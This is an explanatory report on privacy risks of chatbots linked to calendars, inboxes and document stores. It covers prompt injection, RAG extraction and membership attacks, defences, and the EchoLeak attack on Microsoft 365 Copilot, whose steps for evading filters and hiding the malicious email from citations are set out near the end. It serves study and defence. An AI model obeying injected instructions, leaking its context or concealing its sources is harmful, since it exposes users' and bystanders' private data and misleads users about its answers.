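# Privacy risks of chatbots connected to the web, private documents and other tools

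## How a connected chatbot comes to reveal more than it was trained on

A connected chatbot is a language model joined to outside sources or services, such as web search, a document store, an inbox or a payment account. A language model on its own only produces text, and anything it discloses about a person must come from its training or the conversation. Connections give it information it never trained on and ways to send information elsewhere. The people at risk include the user and bystanders who don't use the system but whose information it processes or reveals.

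The context window is the text a model is given when it answers. It holds instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, the conversation so far, and anything that software has fetched from outside. The model carries nothing else over from one answer to the next, so any fact about a user in an answer comes from either training or the context window.

### One question, step by step

Before a chatbot can answer a question like "When is my next appointment?", the user might set up a connector, a standing link between the chatbot and Google Calendar. Google lists the permissions involved and, once the user agrees, issues an access token, a digital credential that lets the chatbot's operator query the account without the password. These tokens are usually issued under the OAuth standard. The permissions can be broader than any one question needs. For example, according to Anthropic's *Use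 Google Workspace connectors*, a help page for the Claude assistant, Google's screen mentions permission to send email, although by default Claude does so only when the user approves the message.

When the question arrives, the operator's software fills the context window with its own instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new question. It may also add memory, which is information the chatbot stored about the user or past tasks for use in later conversations. The context window still lacks the calendar, so the model's first output is a tool call. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. The model writes a structured string that names a tool and supplies parameters, here perhaps a request for all events after the present moment. Software around the model intercepts the string, runs the query and puts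 the result into the context window as more text for the model to work from.

A calendar lookup usually returns more than a time. An entry can include a title such as "oncology follow-up", an address, notes, and the names and email addresses of everyone invited. Claude's connector also reads shared calendars, so it may retrieve a colleague's entries along with the user's own. Even if the assistant replies only "Thursday at three", the other details stay in its context window, where it can use them in the next answer or tool call. Anthropic states that Claude retrieves the minimum it needs and can reach only what the user's Google account could already reach. That access restriction doesn't limit where the material goes once Claude has it.

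Chatbots can keep data they retrieve from connected apps. Anthropic stores retrieved calendar data on its servers with the chat, and deleting the chat deletes the data. ChatGPT can keep retrieved data in more places. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, the assistant may create new memories from connected information where settings permit, and existing chats, saved files and memories remain after a user disconnects an app. Deleting a chat does not disconnect the app. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them or must keep them longer for security or legal reasons.

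Neither company trains its general models directly on connected Google data, but both make an exception for data that appears in the conversation. If a user has allowed training on chats and the assistant mentions the oncology follow-up in a reply, the company can train on that reply but not on the calendar entry itself.

Information also goes to the connected service. When a user asks ChatGPT about an appointment in Google Calendar, Google receives the query. More generally, OpenAI may share relevant conversation content and memories with an app, along with the user's IP address, browser details and approximate location. The app's provider handles this information under its own privacy policy. On eligible Enterprise and Edu plans, authorised administrators can also obtain records that include the request sent to an app and related response information. A single question can therefore leave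 copies with OpenAI, Google and the user's workplace.

Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools and data sources. Its designers tried to limit how far information spreads between tools. The chat application, or "host", keeps the full conversation, while each "server", the program that connects the host to a calendar or database, should receive only the context it needs and should not see into other servers. The MCP specification also requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but it states that the protocol itself cannot enforce such rules, so compliance depends on whoever builds the application.

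If the user had asked about a policy somewhere in ten thousand company files, the assistant would more likely have used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store for relevant passages and places them in the context window before the model answers. RAG often requires an index prepared in advance, so a copy of the material exists before anyone asks a question. If asked to move the appointment to a day when the user's sister is free, the assistant would have worked as an agent, a model that chooses and takes a series of steps using tools. It might read the calendar, search the inbox for the sister's plans and write to her. Each result shapes the next tool call, and the user sees little of what the agent reads.

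### The older worry: memorised training data

Until about 2023, research on the privacy of language models dealt mainly with what they retain from training. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews that work. Researchers extracted large amounts of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by repeatedly prompting it with different opening words. Others showed that models can disclose a person's full name, address and phone number.

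A membership inference attack tries to establish whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Under rigorous conditions, existing attacks do no better than random guessing on the huge corpora used in the first stage of training, largely because the model typically sees each item only once. They work far better on data used in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train the model several times over on a small and often sensitive dataset. Du and colleagues caution that newer attacks, which pool weak signals across whole documents, are again making progress on the large corpora.

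A model memorises nothing new after training ends. If it finished training in January, it cannot disclose from memory an appointment made in February, and its developer can filter the training data or probe the model before release. With a connected chatbot, each new email can add private information that it could reveal, and testing before release cannot cover the emails it will read later. A chatbot can also recall text in its context window much more easily than text from its training data. Du and colleagues note that membership attacks that fail on pre-training data are highly effective on passages in the context window, because the window holds only a few passages and each strongly influences the output.

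### Plugins and browsing, 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, anticipated part of this problem. It describes how GPT-4 could link a Rutgers University email address to a phone number with a New Jersey area code and explain the reasoning. OpenAI warned that, by combining such steps, the model could help in attempts to identify individuals "when augmented with outside data". The same passage suggests that longer context windows and better retrieval might limit privacy risks by tying the model's work to information the user provides. This makes sense if the concern is what the model has learned about strangers, but it doesn't address what happens to the user's information.

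On 23 March 2023 OpenAI launched plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web and connect to services such as Expedia, Slack and Zapier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) presents them as a way to reach information "too recent, too personal, or too specific" for training data. The company named data authorisation and privacy as the main risk of its document retrieval plugin. It also let the browsing plugin fetch pages but not submit forms, and acknowledged that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. A request to fetch a page still sends out information in the page's address.

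Some plugins collected intimate details as part of their normal function. *LLM Platform Security* (2023) examines one called Clinical Trial Radar, which matched patients with medical trials and collected their disease, its stage, past treatments and location. Its only safeguard was an instruction in the plugin's description telling ChatGPT to limit and anonymise what users sent. In a test that June, the researchers did not see ChatGPT try to anonymise anything or warn the user against oversharing.

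### Five ways that personal information gets out

*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) argues that the field has focused too much on memorisation. It distinguishes user interaction data (prompts, feedback, chat histories), system-retrieved data (whatever arrives through RAG, tools and live sources) and publicly available data. In the appointment example, the question belongs to the first group and the calendar entry to the second, while the clinic's public staff page would belong to the third. The paper also sorts incidents into five types. The table shows, as the paper reports them, whose information each type exposes, who gets to see it and what share of privacy research is devoted to it.

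| Type of incident | Whose information | Who sees it | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage: the model reproduces text it memorised | Users; bystanders with public data | Ordinary users, malicious users, bystanders | 48.4% |
| Direct chat leakage: a provider's breach, policy or legal duty exposes transcripts | Users | Bystanders, parties to legal proceedings, malicious outsiders | 43.6% |
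| Indirect chat and context leakage: a model working with tools passes on conversations or retrieved data | Users | Malicious outsiders | 2.0% |
| Indirect attribute inference: a model deduces facts such as location from innocuous material | Bystanders | Malicious users | 5.8% |
| Direct attribute aggregation: a model gathers scattered public facts about one person | Bystanders with public data | Malicious users | 0.2% |

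Direct chat leakage can happen without any fault in the model. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with over a million lines of logs that included chat histories. Aggregation can happen even when a product works as intended. Mireshghallah and Li show a ChatGPT research query that found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. Websites often ask for a pet's name as a security question.

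The classification lists only the user as a victim of context leakage, which is too narrow for connected chatbots. Leaks can also expose other people, since they wrote most of what is in an inbox, and the calendar entry in the example includes every other guest.

For the last column, Mireshghallah and Li collected papers from eight leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and security between 2016 and 2025. They used GPT-4.1 to pick out 1,322 papers on AI privacy and assign each to one incident type by topic. To check the selection, they labelled 50 papers from each field by hand. The model's labels matched theirs on 96% of the machine-learning papers and all of the others. For the incident types, the match was also 96% on another sample of 50 papers.

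Training data leakage and direct chat leakage together account for 92% of the papers. Almost half of that share concerns ways to keep raw data away from a central server, such as training across many devices without pooling their data, or computing on encrypted text. The share about memorisation is therefore well below 92%, though the summary in Northeastern University's *The five crucial ways LLMs can endanger your privacy* is easy to misread on this point. The other three types make up about 8%. They accounted for 4.4% of privacy papers at machine-learning conferences, 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language-processing conferences.

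The smallest figures are rough, since 2% of 1,322 papers is about 26 and 0.2% is two or three. A random check of 50 papers would probably include about one on context leakage and none on aggregation, so 96% agreement is weak evidence that either figure is accurate. Labelling errors could not plausibly account for the whole gap of 92 to 8. Timing explains part of it, since the survey begins seven years before ChatGPT had plugins.

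### When a flow of information is wrong

Whether a disclosure counts as a leak depends on where the information should have stayed. Many researchers judge this using contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information preserves privacy if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the conditions under which it passes.

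A clinic that reminds a patient of an oncology appointment is sending the patient their own health information in confidence. If a colleague later writes to arrange a meeting, the patient's assistant might reply that Thursday at three is taken by an oncology follow-up, when it only needed to say that the patient was busy then. The reply contains the same type of information about the same person, but the sender, the recipient and the conditions of sharing have changed. That makes it a privacy breach, even though nobody broke into anything.

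The theory is hard to turn into a measurement, because people disagree about norms and, as Evertz and colleagues point out, human judgments often diverge from those of models. They therefore test something cruder. They place a secret string $s$ in a tool that the agent can reach, and instruct the agent to keep it confidential. An interaction starts with the operator's instructions and the user's request and grows step by step into a transcript

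$$\tau_n = (x^{sys}, x^{usr}, a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n),$$

where each $a_i$ is either a tool call with its result or a piece of text from the model. A leak has occurred if $s$ appears in any $a_i$ that the attacker can observe. An agent that fails this test will hardly manage subtler confidences. Passing it proves much less, since an exact match misses a paraphrase and the assistant that tells a colleague about the oncology appointment has no secret string to protect.

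### Instructions hidden in content

Evertz and colleagues were testing against indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads content such as an email, a web page or a file and follows instructions hidden in it as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that someone other than the user could attack a model by planting text where it is likely to retrieve it. Researchers had mostly assumed until then that the attacker was the person typing. When Microsoft's Bing Chat read a page open in the user's browser, for example, text invisible to the user could steer it. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw attacks on assistants that read email, find personal data and send it off without any human taking part.

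The weakness arises because the operator's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email all reach the model in one sequence of text. Developers put special markers between the parts and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. The trained model tends to do so, but nothing strictly enforces that priority.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls coining the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison has become dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he writes that programmers largely solved SQL injection because a database can receive the command and the user's text separately and will never run the text. A language model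 has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from everything before it. He concludes that developers should treat a model as "inherently confusable" and use ordinary software to restrict what it can do.

In one experiment, Evertz and colleagues gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model access to Gmail and Google Drive and asked for a summary of the latest email. The email told the model to ignore its previous instructions, find a certain file in Drive and email its contents to the attacker. The file contained a four-digit password, and the model had been instructed to keep passwords secret. The attack worked in 198 of 200 attempts and failed twice because the model misused the tools. In a broader test of ten agents against 14 kinds of attack, at least one kind succeeded against every agent.

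Those were openly available models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, in a test environment without a commercial product's other protections. Commercial products do better. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most attacks of this kind that the company knows of fail because ChatGPT's training leads it to refuse. When the model does comply, a separate check looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it.

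The attacks have also improved. Outside researchers reported one email in 2025 that read like a routine follow-up about restructuring. It mentioned in passing that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles, and asked the assistant to submit a name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack succeeded half the time in testing, though with a user request that suited it well. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

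### The lethal trifecta

If prompt injection cannot be ruled out, the damage depends on what data the model can access and where it can send it. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can get an assistant with all three to retrieve private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but a user can still misuse the assistant to profile a stranger, and the assistant can still overshare without an attacker's involvement.

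The calendar assistant comes close to having all three. Its private data is the calendar, and untrusted content can arrive as an invitation from a stranger, with instructions in the description field. The third element is an exfiltration channel, which is any route by which data can leave the system. It is hard to list every such route. Email is an obvious one, but an image loaded from the attacker's website or a link that the user clicks also works if the model writes the stolen text into the address.

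Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such flaws between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Claude's iOS app and Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the flaw became known as EchoLeak. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, but the models remained as likely as before to follow malicious instructions. Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of these instructions, because an attacker can keep rewording one until it gets through.

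A vendor can block data leaks in its own product, but it can't control what a user connects next. MCP makes it easy to combine tools from different makers, and personal agents such as OpenClaw, Muse and Dots, which have standing access to accounts, encourage the same mixing. Sometimes a single tool is enough to leak private data. Researchers showed in May 2025 that GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues written by anyone, open private code repositories, and publish what it found there in a proposed code change. More often, users combine the capabilities needed for a leak by accident, as when someone who has used a calendar connector safely for a year adds a tool that sends email.

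## Private documents drawn out of retrieval systems by questioning

Someone who can question a RAG chatbot directly can receive private data in its answers, whereas an attacker who hides instructions in a calendar invitation still needs a way to get the data out. Suppose a clinic lets the chatbot on its website consult past patients' records to improve its advice. The clinic wants visitors to benefit from those records without reading them. Since 2024, researchers have shown that an ordinary user can often extract a large part of such a collection of records using only the chat box.

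### How a passage reaches the prompt

The operator first splits each document into passages, or "chunks". Some systems cut at a fixed length, with a little overlap between passages, while others cut at the ends of sentences or keep each email whole. An embedding model then turns every passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

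When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector $q$ in the same way and compares it with each passage vector $d$. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little in common. Suppose a visitor asks the clinic's chatbot about common side effects of radiation therapy. With invented vectors of only three numbers, and $q=(3,4,0)$, the scores might be:

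| Passage in the store | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet on radiation therapy | (4, 3, 0) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| Letter about a named patient's reaction to it | (2, 2, 1) | 14 / (5 × 3) | 0.93 |
| Directions to the car park | (2, −1, 2) | 2 / (5 × 3) | 0.13 |

The software keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores. If $k$ is 2, it keeps the leaflet and the letter. It then combines the operator's instructions, the two passages and the question into a prompt and sends it to the model.

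The model can't reproduce the letter while it sits in the store, but after that last step the letter is in the context window, and the model can repeat it as easily as the question. The score measures only whether a passage is relevant, not whether the person asking is allowed to read it. Company search tools often check permissions before this point, but the systems in these experiments gave every user access to the same store. Private details can also leak without an attacker. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes a medical assistant that inadvertently includes details of an identifiable patient when answering a general question about radiation therapy.

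Basic retrieval also returns $k$ passages no matter how poorly they match the query. If a visitor asks the clinic's chatbot about medieval shipbuilding, the software still fetches two records, so an attacker can start without knowing anything about the store.

### Asking for the context back

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built retrieval databases from 200,000 doctor–patient dialogues and 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Each query combined text to steer the retrieval with a command telling the model to repeat what it had received. When the steering text was random web text, 116 of 250 queries made GPT-3.5 copy at least 20 consecutive tokens from the emails, and 115 of 250 did so for the medical dialogues.

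Attackers did better when they sought a particular kind of information. Queries that named diseases extracted 148 relevant dialogues from GPT-3.5 in 250 attempts. Queries built on phrases that usually come before contact details extracted 205 pieces of personal information from the emails, and 256 when the model was the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Without a command, the model copied little, but a very long command made the query vectors too alike, so they retrieved a smaller variety of passages.

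To make sure that models were copying from the retrieval store and not from memory, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, filled the store with 1,165 Wikipedia articles created after November 2023, too recent for the models to have seen in training. They scored the overlap between the output and the retrieved text from 0 to 100. Llama 2's chat models scored 80 with 7 billion parameters and 90 with 70 billion, while Qwen1.5-Chat, with 72 billion, scored 99. Instruction tuning, which makes chatbots useful by teaching them to carry out requests, also raised the score by an average of 66 points across four models.

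The team also attacked a commercial product, OpenAI's GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build and upload files to. A plain request for the context failed, but a request phrased in terms of the product's own file-search tool worked on all 25 GPTs that the team chose from fields such as law, finance and medicine. Seventeen leaked text on the first query and the rest on the second, at about 750 words a query.

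With 100 questions that the GPTs had written themselves, the researchers then recovered 42% of a 77,000-word novel (about 32,000 words) and 3% of the 1.57-million-word Wikipedia collection (roughly 50,000 words). An attacker gets only what each query returns, so the same number of queries extracts a smaller share of a larger store, but not necessarily less text.

### Newer models and more systematic attacks

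These results come from early 2024, but newer models are still vulnerable. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six published attacks, with 200 queries each, against models that include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. They measured the number of distinct passages leaked as a percentage of the maximum that 200 queries could have returned. The highest figure was 88.3%, for Gemini 3 Flash with a collection of Enron emails. The figure for GPT-5.1 with the same emails was 83.2%. Both results came from the attack in *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), which uses an openly available model to write each new query automatically from keywords in text already leaked.

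The same attack extracted only 6.8% from DeepSeek-V3, though another attack extracted 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues explain these differences by estimating leakage as roughly the share of queries with which the model complies, multiplied by the share of possible passages that the queries reach. For GPT-5.1 that gives 0.99 × 0.857, or about 85%, close to the measured 83.2%. For DeepSeek-V3 it gives 0.12 × 0.754, or 9%. The queries reached a similar range of emails in both cases, but DeepSeek-V3 usually didn't repeat them. Across the models tested, those that followed instructions better tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of 0.58.

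The attacker doesn't need a language model. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) take a passage they have already stolen and swap words in it until its vector is far from the vectors of all the text seen so far. The altered passage makes little sense to a reader, but it sends the retrieval software to an unexplored part of the store. In 1,000 to 2,000 queries, they recovered 68.5% to 96.9% of the documents in each of five 1,000-document stores. The models behind these stores were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

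### Questions that look harmless

The attacks described so far all end with an instruction to copy, which a filter can look for. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead ask questions a curious user might ask, such as how doctors diagnose genetic disorders. Their program tracks which topics produce informative answers, moves to neighbouring topics, and starts elsewhere once the answers become repetitive. They report extracting over 91% of text chunks, with 96% of queries succeeding, despite filters on both questions and answers.

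Other groups extracted less with this method. In the *LeakDojo* tests, it leaked between 8% and 30% of the possible maximum from GPT-5.1, but these tests count copied text and so miss good paraphrases. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the documents the software retrieved in response to the questions, and found that the method reached 46.1% of a store on average.

Their own method reached 66.8%, using 1,000 questions on stores of 1,000 documents. It maps the people, things and relationships mentioned in the answers, then uses the gaps to choose the next questions. If a company's support chatbot has revealed the fixes for two faults but not for a third, the next question concerns the third. On a store of medical dialogues, the method reached 65% to 81%, depending on the model. In one set-up, reaching 70% of the dialogues took 568 questions, which would cost about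 $11 at the commercial rate that Yao and colleagues cite.

Those percentages would be lower for a larger store. Each question retrieved ten documents, so 1,000 questions made 10,000 retrievals from a store of 1,000 documents. The same number of questions could reach at most 10% of the full medical collection, which has about 100,000 dialogues. A document also counts as covered once the software retrieves it, even if the answer reveals only part of it. Still, the answers contained enough information to build a rival chatbot that could respond to between 38% and 53% of test questions on three scientific and medical stores.

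If a company's private documents are valuable for their facts, a paraphrase may be as damaging as a copy, while the harm to a patient depends more on whether the answer keeps identifying details. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, found that harmless-looking questions mostly produce paraphrases, with much less sensitive content than direct commands produce. An attacker can still separate private material from general material by comparing the chatbot's answers with those of an ordinary model that lacks the documents. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* reports over 90% extraction accuracy with this method when the documents cover a single field.

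### Learning only that a document is there

The mere presence of a document in a chatbot's document store can reveal private information. Someone who has a copy of a patient's referral letter, and learns that it is also in the document store of an addiction clinic's chatbot, knows where the patient went for treatment. This is membership inference applied to the document store instead of the training data.

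Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start with the text of the document they are looking for. One model writes 30 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without it, and another works out the right answers from the text. Each question opens with a short description of the topic, so that the chatbot's software will retrieve the document if it is there. The attackers then compute

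$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[r_i=g_i]-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[r_i=\text{unknown}]\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the chatbot's answer, $g_i$ is the right one, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for "I don't know". Take $\lambda=0.5$. A chatbot that gets 27 of 30 questions right and pleads ignorance once scores 0.88. One that gets 12 right and pleads ignorance 14 times scores 0.17, and probably doesn't have the document.

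In tests on four models and three collections of scientific and medical texts, a document in the store scored higher than an absent one 93% to 99.5% of the time. The attack cost less than two cents per document. A detector based on GPT-4o flagged 1.2% of the questions, compared with 63% to 100% of the queries in earlier attacks.

The method is less reliable when false alarms must be rare. If attackers accept only one false alarm per hundred absent documents, they find between 26% and 91% of the documents present. The weaker results come largely from documents whose contents the model already knew. Private letters should be harder for the model to guess, so the attack might work better on them, but the experiments didn't include any. Attackers may not need a document's exact text. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026)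 reports strong results for a related attack that uses only a paraphrase.

### Retrieval can protect training data

Some researchers have proposed using retrieval to protect privacy, by training the model on low-risk text and keeping sensitive material in a separate store. Zeng and colleagues found that retrieved text also makes a model less likely to recite its training data. They used GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model whose training text is public and includes the Enron emails. They sent it 5,000 prompts designed to draw out contact details, and gave it the openings of 1,000 training passages to see how many it would complete. They then repeated both tests with different stores attached.

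| Store attached | Email addresses from training | Phone numbers from training | Email addresses from the store | Phone numbers from the store | Training passages completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | – | – | 213 |
| Medical dialogues | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Wikipedia text | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Emails from another organisation | 4 | 17 | 20 | 65 | 33 |

Adding random characters to the prompt hardly changed the number of completed passages, so extra length alone doesn't explain the drop. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text changes what the model predicts. When the context window contains only a question, the model relies on patterns from training, but several retrieved paragraphs about back pain make an Enron phone number an unlikely continuation.

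This protection depends on the store holding nothing sensitive. With a store of other people's emails attached, the model gave out 82 phone numbers in total, three times as many as with no store (last row of the table). The evidence for the protection comes from a single small model.

### What the defences cost

The easiest defence is for the operator to instruct the model not to repeat its context. When Qi, Zhang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3, the share of text they could reconstruct fell only from 88.9% to 87.6%. It fell to 52.3% when they also changed how the model processes the order of its input, but an operator who rents a model from another company generally can't make that change.

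**Similarity thresholds** discard passages that score too low, even if they are among the top $k$. They work well against nonsense queries, which typically scored about 0.2 in tests by Qi, Sahu and colleagues. More natural queries scored about 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 or above stopped nearly all the attacks but also discarded many passages that honest users needed. No sensible threshold would help in the radiation example, because the patient's letter scores 0.93.

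**Summarising** condenses the retrieved passages before the answering model sees them. Zeng and colleagues found that it roughly halved the leakage from random queries. It did little against targeted queries, and more personal details leaked from the Enron emails than without it. A summary keeps whatever is relevant to the query, including phone numbers if an attacker is looking for them. Zhang and colleagues found that summarising also made answers less faithful to the documents. In their tests, systems whose answers stayed closer to the documents generally leaked more.

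**Filtering** works well against crude attacks. When Zhang and colleagues had a model screen incoming queries, most attacks on a financial store recovered less than 1%. When they disguised the copying as a reasoning task, the best attack still recovered 59.6%. A second filter, which blocked answers that overlapped too much with the retrieved text, cut this to 26.5%. General moderation tools do worse. Coşğun and colleagues recovered 50.7% to 96.3% with one checking both queries and answers. Filters can also block honest users. The overlap filter would stop an employee who needs the exact wording of a policy, and a commercial detector tested by Naseh and colleagues flagged 12.6% of the questions in one set of ordinary queries but only 5% of their attack queries.

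Some systems rewrite each question before searching, partly to remove hidden instructions. This rewriting helped the attack by Yao and colleagues. The attack's average coverage with one model rose from 69% to 74% because the clearer questions retrieved more varied documents.

**Differential privacy** offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a filter. It adds random noise so that no single record can change the output much. Formally, for any two stores $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs $O$,

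$$P[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in O]+\delta,$$

where $M$ is the system, $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, one person's record can make an answer at most about 1.1 times as likely, ignoring $\delta$. The budgets add up, though. By the simplest accounting, 100 such answers have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000.

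A chatbot that answers many questions has to add more noise to each answer to stay within a fixed privacy budget, which makes the answers worse. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds the noise to the similarity scores, and keeps part of the benefit of retrieval only at relatively weak privacy settings. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that noise can make the retrieved material less useful and so lead the model to invent more. Its method gives the model frequent keywords, selected with noise, instead of whole passages.

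*Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes replacing the documents with synthetic ones instead. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) combines this with differential privacy. It uses the privacy budget once, to generate a synthetic store, and the chatbot can then answer any number of questions from that store without further privacy loss. A doctor could use the store to learn what patients on a drug commonly report, but not to reliably find out what one patient reported, because differential privacy is designed to hide individual patients' data. A hospital that needs to look up individual patients has to keep the real records searchable and control who can search them.

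## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the leaks found in it, 2025–2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that runs inside Outlook, Teams, Word and other Microsoft programs. Organisations were paying for 15 million seats in early 2026, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches that employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, along with the company's internal SharePoint sites. It has the same permissions as the employee, so it retrieves only what the employee could already open. People outside the organisation can't question it.

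These rules block the simplest attack on a document store, in which a stranger asks for other people's records. They don't stop an employee from receiving files the employer never meant to share, or strangers from sending email, which Copilot also reads.

### Files that nobody used to find

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes guidance in which Microsoft told customers that Copilot shows organisational data only to users who have at least permission to view it. Many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended. Some sites are open to the whole company, some files have public links, and some groups have members whose access nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft describes such oversharing as one of the most common risks for companies introducing Copilot and publishes a plan for fixing it.

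Suppose a manager gives the whole company access to a folder because three colleagues need a file in it, and later saves a redundancy plan there. Any employee can open the plan, but to find it they would have to know that the folder exists or guess what to search for. Copilot searches on the employee's behalf and picks out whatever seems relevant, so an employee who asks for help writing next quarter's goals might receive the redundancy plan without looking for it. A comic video that circulated on TikTok in December 2026 had almost the same plot.

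Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. He thinks the designers of permission systems assumed that tedious searching would deter curious people, but tedium doesn't deter software. Bargury gave no figures, and Zenity sells tools for monitoring agents. But two-thirds of organisations in a survey by CoreView, another vendor, had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential data, according to *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026).

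In such a case, no access control fails, because Copilot applies the permissions exactly as someone set them. The permissions let people read a file they weren't supposed to see, and the mistake went unnoticed because the file was hard to find. A company can review its permissions, but this may take a long time in an organisation with thousands of sites. A quicker option is a setting called Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a chosen SharePoint site from Copilot, though employees who find the site some other way can still open its files.

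### EchoLeak: an email nobody opened

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed an attack on Copilot that it named EchoLeak. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker only had to send the victim one email. Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the message or click on anything. The victim did have to ask Copilot a question, but employees who have Copilot do that in their ordinary work.

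Ravia (2025) describes the stages of the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The email first had to enter Copilot's context window. Copilot would retrieve a short message about one subject only if the victim asked about that subject. Aim's researchers therefore wrote a long message with sections on many things employees ask about, such as leave and onboarding new staff, and repeated their instructions in each section. If the retrieval software split the message into passages, each passage would match different questions.

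The researchers had also considered disguising copies of the same text. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, they found that adding or swapping characters could reduce the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy to 0.7, lower than the score between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. A language model would probably still understand the altered text, so an attacker could use many such copies to match the whole range of likely questions. The researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used and used the long message instead. Copilot retrieved it when they asked about various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

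The message also had to get past a classifier, a program Microsoft had trained to recognise indirect prompt injection and keep it from the model. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were for the person receiving the email, and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Office email is full of such instructions, so the classifier had little to distinguish this message from the rest.

Once in the context window, the instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information there and write it into a web address belonging to the attacker. Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common notation.

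A link is useless to the attacker until someone clicks on it, so the researchers had the model present the address as the location of an image, which browsers load automatically. Another safeguard blocked this. Microsoft had given the browser a list of sites from which a Copilot page could load images, and the attacker's site was not on it.

The list included many of Microsoft's own services, and the researchers searched them for one that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service worked without an invitation. The browser requested an image from the Teams server, which the list allowed, and the server forwarded the request, including the stolen text, to the attacker.

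The email also contained an instruction never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot normally lists the sources behind an answer, and this instruction kept the malicious email off that list.

Suppose an employee asked how much parental leave the company offers. Copilot might retrieve the leave policy, a private message to the personnel department about a pregnancy, and the attacker's email. It could then answer the question correctly while an invisible image request sent the news of the pregnancy to the attacker. The attack could take anything in the context window, including earlier parts of the chat, but the attacker could not control what the victim asked.

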